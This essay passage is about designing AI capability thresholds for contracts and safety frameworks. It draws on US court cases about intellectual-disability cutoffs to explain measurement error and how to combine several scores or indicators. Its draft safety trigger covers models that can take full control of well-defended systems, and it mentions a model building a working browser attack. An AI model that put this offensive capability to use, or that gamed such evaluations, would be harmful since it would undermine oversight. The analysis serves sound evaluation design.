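Some rights are harder to settle afterwards. Under Microsoft and OpenAI's 2025 agreement, Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods was to end once a panel verified AGI, or after 2030 at the latest. If verification had taken nine months, Microsoft would have had nine more months to learn those methods, and OpenAI could not have taken that knowledge back. A contract could withhold the most sensitive material during verification, but then OpenAI could cut off Microsoft's access to it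 by declaring AGI, even falsely.

Premise 5 fails for safeguards if the trigger has to wait for a finished record of work. The record can still help check forecasts. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it expected its progress to double, and a year later its logs and models should show whether it did. If a developer's forecasts are repeatedly too low, outsiders will have good reason to make it act earlier next time.

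## Cutoffs, measurement error and rules for combining evidence

Even when evidence about an AI system arrives in time, someone has to use it to make a yes-or-no decision. American courts have had to make such decisions about intellectual disability since 2002, when the diagnosis began to determine whether a state could execute a prisoner. A clinician who is unsure can arrange some help and reassess the person in a year, but a judge has to choose, and both sides have a strong interest in how the judge reads the scores.

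### A diagnosis becomes a legal rule

Daryl Atkins robbed and murdered a man in Virginia. One psychologist told the jury that Atkins had an IQ of 59, and another that he was of at least average intelligence. At the time, juries weighed disability case by case, alongside everything else they knew about the defendant, and this jury sentenced Atkins to death.

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court replaced that approach with a flat ban on executing people with intellectual disability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause’s Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026), the court reasoned that such people are less to blame for their crimes and less able to adjust their behavior in response to the threat of punishment. The court cited the clinical definition but left the states to decide who qualifies.

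Florida used an IQ of 70 as an absolute cutoff. The state had sentenced Freddie Lee Hall to death for a 1978 murder. He had taken nine IQ tests over 40 years, with scores from 60 to 80, but a court excluded the two scores below 70 for evidentiary reasons. Because the remaining scores were all above 70, Florida's courts treated evidence about how Hall managed everyday life as irrelevant, although his teachers had repeatedly identified him as intellectually disabled.

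The Supreme Court, in *Hall v. Florida* (2014), struck down this rule by five votes to four, because Florida had ignored the standard error of measurement. This is the typical distance between an observed score and the score that a perfectly reliable test would give. It depends on the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people:

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability).

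For an IQ test with a reliability of 0.97, that is

15 × √0.03 ≈ 2.6 points.

About 95% of observed scores fall within 1.96 standard errors, or about five points, of the true score. Hall's lowest remaining score, 71, therefore had a range of about 66 to 76. The court held that when the range includes 70, the prisoner must be able to present other evidence, including evidence of adaptive deficits. Such a range doesn't prove that the prisoner is disabled, but a court can't rule out disability from the score alone.

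Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that clinicians write their definitions for other purposes and keep changing them. AAIDD, for example, raised its IQ limit in 1992 and went back to about 70 in 2002. Alito also thought adaptive functioning might matter more for social services than for deciding how much someone is to blame. His warning is reasonable for anyone who borrows a measure. A contract that refers to a public benchmark should at least name the version, or the benchmark's owner could change the contract's terms by updating the test.

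### Why strengths do not cancel deficits

Bobby James Moore shot a shop worker during a robbery in Texas in 1980. At 13, he did not understand the days of the week or that subtraction is the reverse of addition. A state judge accepted six of his IQ scores, which averaged 70.66, and found that he was about two standard deviations below the mean in all three adaptive domains.

The state's highest criminal court disagreed. It kept only two scores, 74 and 78, and disregarded the lower ends of their ranges. It also pointed to things Moore could do, such as surviving on the streets, mowing lawns and playing pool for money. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning in *Moore v. Texas* (2017). It held that the Texas court had to consider adaptive functioning because the score of 74 had a range of 69 to 79, and that the court had done so wrongly by weighing Moore's strengths against his deficits.

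A clinician looks for a serious limitation in at least one domain, and a skill in another domain is not evidence against that limitation. A man who plays pool well may still be unable to work out whether he can afford his rent. The court allowed that clinicians might weigh strengths against weaknesses within a single domain, but it objected to offsetting deficits with unconnected strengths.

The Texas court reached the same result again, and in 2019 the Supreme Court reversed it and concluded that Moore was intellectually disabled. One of the Texas court's mistakes, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Supreme Court Reverses Death Sentence for Texas Man with Intellectual Disability*, was to rely on legal papers Moore filed as evidence that he could read and write, without establishing whether he had written them himself or had help. Chief Justice John Roberts, who had dissented two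 years earlier, now agreed with the Supreme Court's result, according to SCOTUSblog's *Moore v. Texas*.

An average lets strengths offset deficits. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which average 69.5%. If the threshold for replacing office staff were an average of 65%, the model would pass because it is good at mathematics that most office staff never do. A threshold for replacing staff therefore needs a minimum score for each kind of work.

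### Joseph Smith's five scores

Joseph Smith took part in a murder in Alabama in 1997, and a court sentenced him to death. His five IQ scores are 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. Alabama requires a prisoner who claims to be intellectually disabled to show that he probably has an IQ of 70 or below, as well as adaptive deficits that began before he was 18. A federal judge called Smith's intellectual functioning a "close case", considered how he had managed in everyday life, and found in 2021 that he was intellectually disabled.

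An appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court sent the case back in 2024 for a clearer explanation, then took it up again to decide how courts may consider several IQ scores together. On 21 May 2026, it dismissed the case, *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), saying only that it should not have agreed to hear it. The ruling in Smith's favour therefore stands, and courts still have no agreed method for combining scores.

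The answer depends heavily on the method. With a standard error of 2.6, the score of 72 has a 95% range of about 67 to 77, which includes 70. But the average of the five scores is 74.6, and averaging reduces error. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the average is

2.6 / √5 ≈ 1.16,

so the range is about 72.3 to 76.9, which excludes 70. Alabama mentioned several methods that a court could use. The table applies three of them, along with the lowest score, and assumes the same reliability for every test.

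| Method | Estimate | 95% range | Does it include 70? |
|---|---|---|---|
| lowest score | 72 | 67 to 77 | yes |
| average, with independent errors | 74.6 | 72.3 to 76.9 | no |
| highest score | 78 | 73 to 83 | no |
| overlap of all five ranges | none | 73 to 77 | no |

The errors may not be independent. In Hall's case, the Supreme Court noted that examiners can repeat the same mistake, so several similar scores may all be wrong. Practice on earlier tests can raise later scores, and out-of-date norms raise all of them. If the norms for each of Smith's tests were ten years old, they would add about three points to each score. The corrected average would then be 71.6, with a range of 69.3 to 73.9, which includes 70. More tests with the same fault would narrow the range without correcting the error.

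Psychologists can also calculate a composite score, which shows how unusual it is to do badly on all the tests. Like Marta's domain score on the Vineland, it comes out lower than the plain average. If any two of the tests have a correlation of r, Smith's composite is

100 − 25.4 / √((1 + 4r) / 5),

where 25.4 is the distance of the average score from 100. With a correlation of 0.85, the composite is 72.9 and its range is 70.5 to 75.3. With a correlation of 0.80, it is 72.3 and the range is 69.8 to 74.8. Two experts could agree about everything except that small difference and still disagree about whether the range includes 70.

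Showing that a range includes 70 is also much weaker evidence than showing that the IQ is probably 70 or below. Based on the score of 72 alone, the chance that Smith's true IQ was 70 or lower would be only about 22%. The other four scores lower it further, unless the tests share a fault. Smith was very unlikely to win on the scores alone, so the case depended on whether a judge could use evidence about his everyday life to settle a doubt about his intelligence.

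### What the justices disagreed about

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, defended the dismissal. Both sides accepted that the Constitution prescribes no single formula. None of the experts in the lower court had combined the scores mathematically, and Alabama had not argued there that they should. Sotomayor also saw little confusion among other courts, because Smith's lawyers had found only 43 cases in 12 years in which judges evaluated several scores.

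Sotomayor also thought the federal judge had done what clinicians do: look at all the scores with their ranges, listen to the experts and consider how the person functions. AAIDD had told the court that when someone's scores cluster far from 100, the true score may be even farther away, and attributed this to regression to the mean. But regression to the mean normally moves the estimate closer to 100. With a reliability of 0.97, the best estimate of the true score from a single score of 72 is 100 − (0.97 × 28), or about 72.8. The composite calculation gives AAIDD's conclusion some support, though for a different reason.

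In the main dissent, Alito wanted to tell lower courts that they could use a composite score, the median or an expert's judgement of where the scores cluster, and could reject a claim if the result was above 70. Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Clarence Thomas joined that part. Only Thomas joined the part criticising how the lower courts had treated Smith's scores, and he alone would have overruled *Atkins*.

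Alito's best argument is against letting the lower end of the lowest score's error range decide. He imagined a student who takes a test every year and scores 100 five times, in the 90s five times, in the 80s once and 71 once. Nobody would think that student's true IQ was 70. The rule also errs more often as people take more tests. With a standard error of 2.6, someone with a true IQ of 80 has about a 3% chance of a score whose range includes 70 on one test, but about a 26% chance of at least one such score in ten. But as Sotomayor pointed out, the appeals court had expressly rejected this rule in 2024. Much of the dissent is therefore directed at an opinion that no longer had any force.

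Alito's argument that high scores deserve more trust than low ones is less convincing. He based this on a psychiatrist's view that there is "no reason why" a test would overestimate someone's intelligence. Poor effort and anxiety do lower scores, but practice, lucky guesses and outdated norms raise them.

Alito also objected that the lower courts had used Smith's everyday difficulties, such as trouble buying groceries, to conclude that his IQ was lower than his scores. Sotomayor answered that the judge had not adjusted any score but had weighed the error ranges together with other evidence of Smith's mental abilities. But if the same evidence can satisfy both the intelligence requirement and the adaptive functioning requirement, the intelligence requirement does less to limit who qualifies. A contract that required both a test score and a record of work would have the same weakness if a good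 record could make up for a failed test.

The justices also differed over whether courts needed a fixed rule. Alito feared that the outcome would depend on which expert a judge believed, and the lower courts had admitted that it largely did in Smith's case. Sotomayor replied that one of Alito's methods also relies on an expert's judgement. She was right, but a state could still choose the median or the composite in advance. The parties to an AI contract have more freedom than a court and can choose a rule before anyone knows the scores.

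### Requiring both indicators or either one

A diagnosis of intellectual disability requires both of its main criteria, while Anthropic's automated research threshold needs only one of two, replacement or acceleration.

Suppose a trigger has two indicators. Each correctly identifies 80% of the systems that have crossed the threshold and wrongly flags 10% of those that haven't. If their mistakes are independent, requiring both indicators catches 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of true cases and wrongly flags 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the other systems. Requiring either one misses only the true cases that both miss, so it catches 1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 96%, but it wrongly flags 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19% of the other systems.

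| Rule | True cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| one indicator alone | 80% | 10% |
| both | 64% | 1% |
| either | 96% | 19% |

The better rule depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose ten in every 100 systems have really crossed the threshold. On average, "both" misses 3.6 of them and raises 0.9 false alarms, while "either" misses 0.4 and raises 17.1. If the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, as they might be in a contract where one side gains what the other loses, "both" is far better, with 4.5 mistakes against 17.5. If missing a dangerous model is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, and each false alarm counts as 1, the total harm is about 73 for "both" and 25 for "either". With these numbers, "either" becomes the better rule once a miss is about five times as harmful as a false alarm.

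The result also depends on how common true cases are. If half of all systems had crossed the threshold, "either" would make fewer mistakes even when both kinds of mistake were equally serious. But a developer that gains from declaring AGI may be able to do so every quarter. If the assessments were independent, a system below the threshold would have a 57% chance of passing at least once in a year under "either", but only a 4% chance under "both". A system that wrongly fails under "both" can be assessed again, and the parties can backdate the result. This is usually a good reason to require both in a contract.

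Failing to flag a dangerous model may do harm that can't be repaired, while a false alarm mostly wastes money and time. An "either" rule, which triggers safeguards when either indicator crosses its cutoff, is therefore the natural choice. But false alarms still need to be limited, because a framework that flagged one safe model in five would give its developer a strong reason to weaken the indicators.

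These percentages hold only if the indicators' errors are independent. If both indicators depend on the same company's logs, a gap in the logs could cause errors in both. If the indicators always agree, both rules give the same 80% and 10% as one indicator alone.

Real rules often mix the two. The diagnosis requires both criteria, but a deficit in any one domain meets the adaptive one. Anthropic's acceleration condition requires both a doubled pace and a plausible link to automated research. If each part performed like the indicators above, the acceleration condition alone would catch 64% of cases, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Adding the replacement condition as an alternative would raise those rates to about 93% and 11% for the whole threshold. The true figures are unknown, partly because Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed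 its thresholds.

### Two draft triggers

An early Anthropic warning line, quoted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, was much more specific. A model reached the line if it succeeded on at least half of a set of five tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. A task counted as a success if the model solved it at least once in ten attempts. Under that rule, a model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts has about a 52% chance of being credited with a task.

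The line included no rule for treating a result close to the cutoff. A later Anthropic policy let the company deploy a model that was "sufficiently far away" from its thresholds, a phrase that two honest assessors could easily interpret differently. The drafts below use invented numerical margins, and real parties would have to negotiate their own.

| | Contract | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
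| What it decides | when an investor's share of revenue ends | when a developer must add strict safeguards against cyberattacks |
| Measure | share of jobs that reviewers accept in eight named occupations, from a record of 400 real jobs and a confidential test of 400 more; cutoff 80% for each | chance per attempt of taking full control of a well-defended system, cutoff 1%; or any such attack in the logs of authorised security work |
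| Support allowed | the software the developer normally sells, and no more checking than a human professional gets | any software, many helper agents, a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and two programmers who are not security specialists |
| Duration | six months, using a saved copy of the model | six weeks before staff start using the model, then again every three months |
| Assessor | one reviewer chosen by each side, and a third who settles disagreements | an outside team that can publish its verdict without the developer's approval |
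| Error margin | the whole 95% range must be above the cutoff | the developer must show with 95% confidence that the chance is below the cutoff |
| Rule | both the record and the test, with no occupation clearly below 60% | either the attack tests or the logs |

The contract's 80% cutoff makes sense only if reviewers who don't know who did the work would accept a higher share of human professionals' work, perhaps 90%. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human code they reviewed, so the parties should measure the human acceptance rate before they set the cutoff. These reviewers would answer a stated question, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI never published the criteria for their planned expert panel.

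Suppose the model easily passes the confidential test, and reviewers accept 83% of its real jobs. The standard error is

√(0.83 × 0.17 / 400) ≈ 1.9 percentage points,

so the 95% range is about 79.3% to 86.7%. That includes the cutoff, and the developer hasn't yet proved its case. The contract could allow a single extension to 1,200 jobs. If the share stays at 83%, the range narrows to between 80.9% and 85.1%, and the investor's share of revenue ends from the day of the declaration. The parties should allow only one extension, because a developer that could keep adding jobs until the result looked good would eventually have a good chance of passing by luck.

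The jobs should also come from different clients. Suppose each client supplied ten jobs, and results for the same client had a correlation of 0.15 because its files were all tidy or all messy. Even with 1,200 jobs, the range would be about 79.7% to 86.3%, and the model would fail.

Good work in other occupations can't make up for very weak work in one. If reviewers accept only 20 of the model's 50 bookkeeping jobs, the range for its acceptance rate is about 26% to 54%, entirely below the minimum of 60%. The investor then keeps its share of revenue even if the model is excellent at the other seven occupations, because a firm that still needs bookkeepers has not replaced its office staff.

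Doubt has the opposite effect under the safety trigger, because the developer must add safeguards unless it shows that the model's chance of success is below 1%. Suppose the model fails in all 200 of its attempts to take over a well-defended system. If the attempts are independent, its true chance of success could still be as high as 1.5%, because at that rate 200 failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time. The developer must therefore add the safeguards. To avoid them, it would need to see about 300 failures in a row.

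If 300 failures come from 30 attempts on each of ten systems, and the model always fails on a given system for the same reason, the developer has only ten independent results. The model might still be able to break into as many as 26% of similar systems. The outside team should therefore count systems as well as attempts, which would make it very hard for the developer to show that a capable model is below the cutoff.

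An assessment based on the logs can also miss a model that is close to succeeding. Suppose the logs show that the model took over a browser that lacked some of its usual protections. This doesn't count under the draft, but Astra went from the same point to a working attack on the official release in 12 hours. A better draft would require the developer to keep the safeguards in place after a partial success like this, and give the model more time before the assessor decides.
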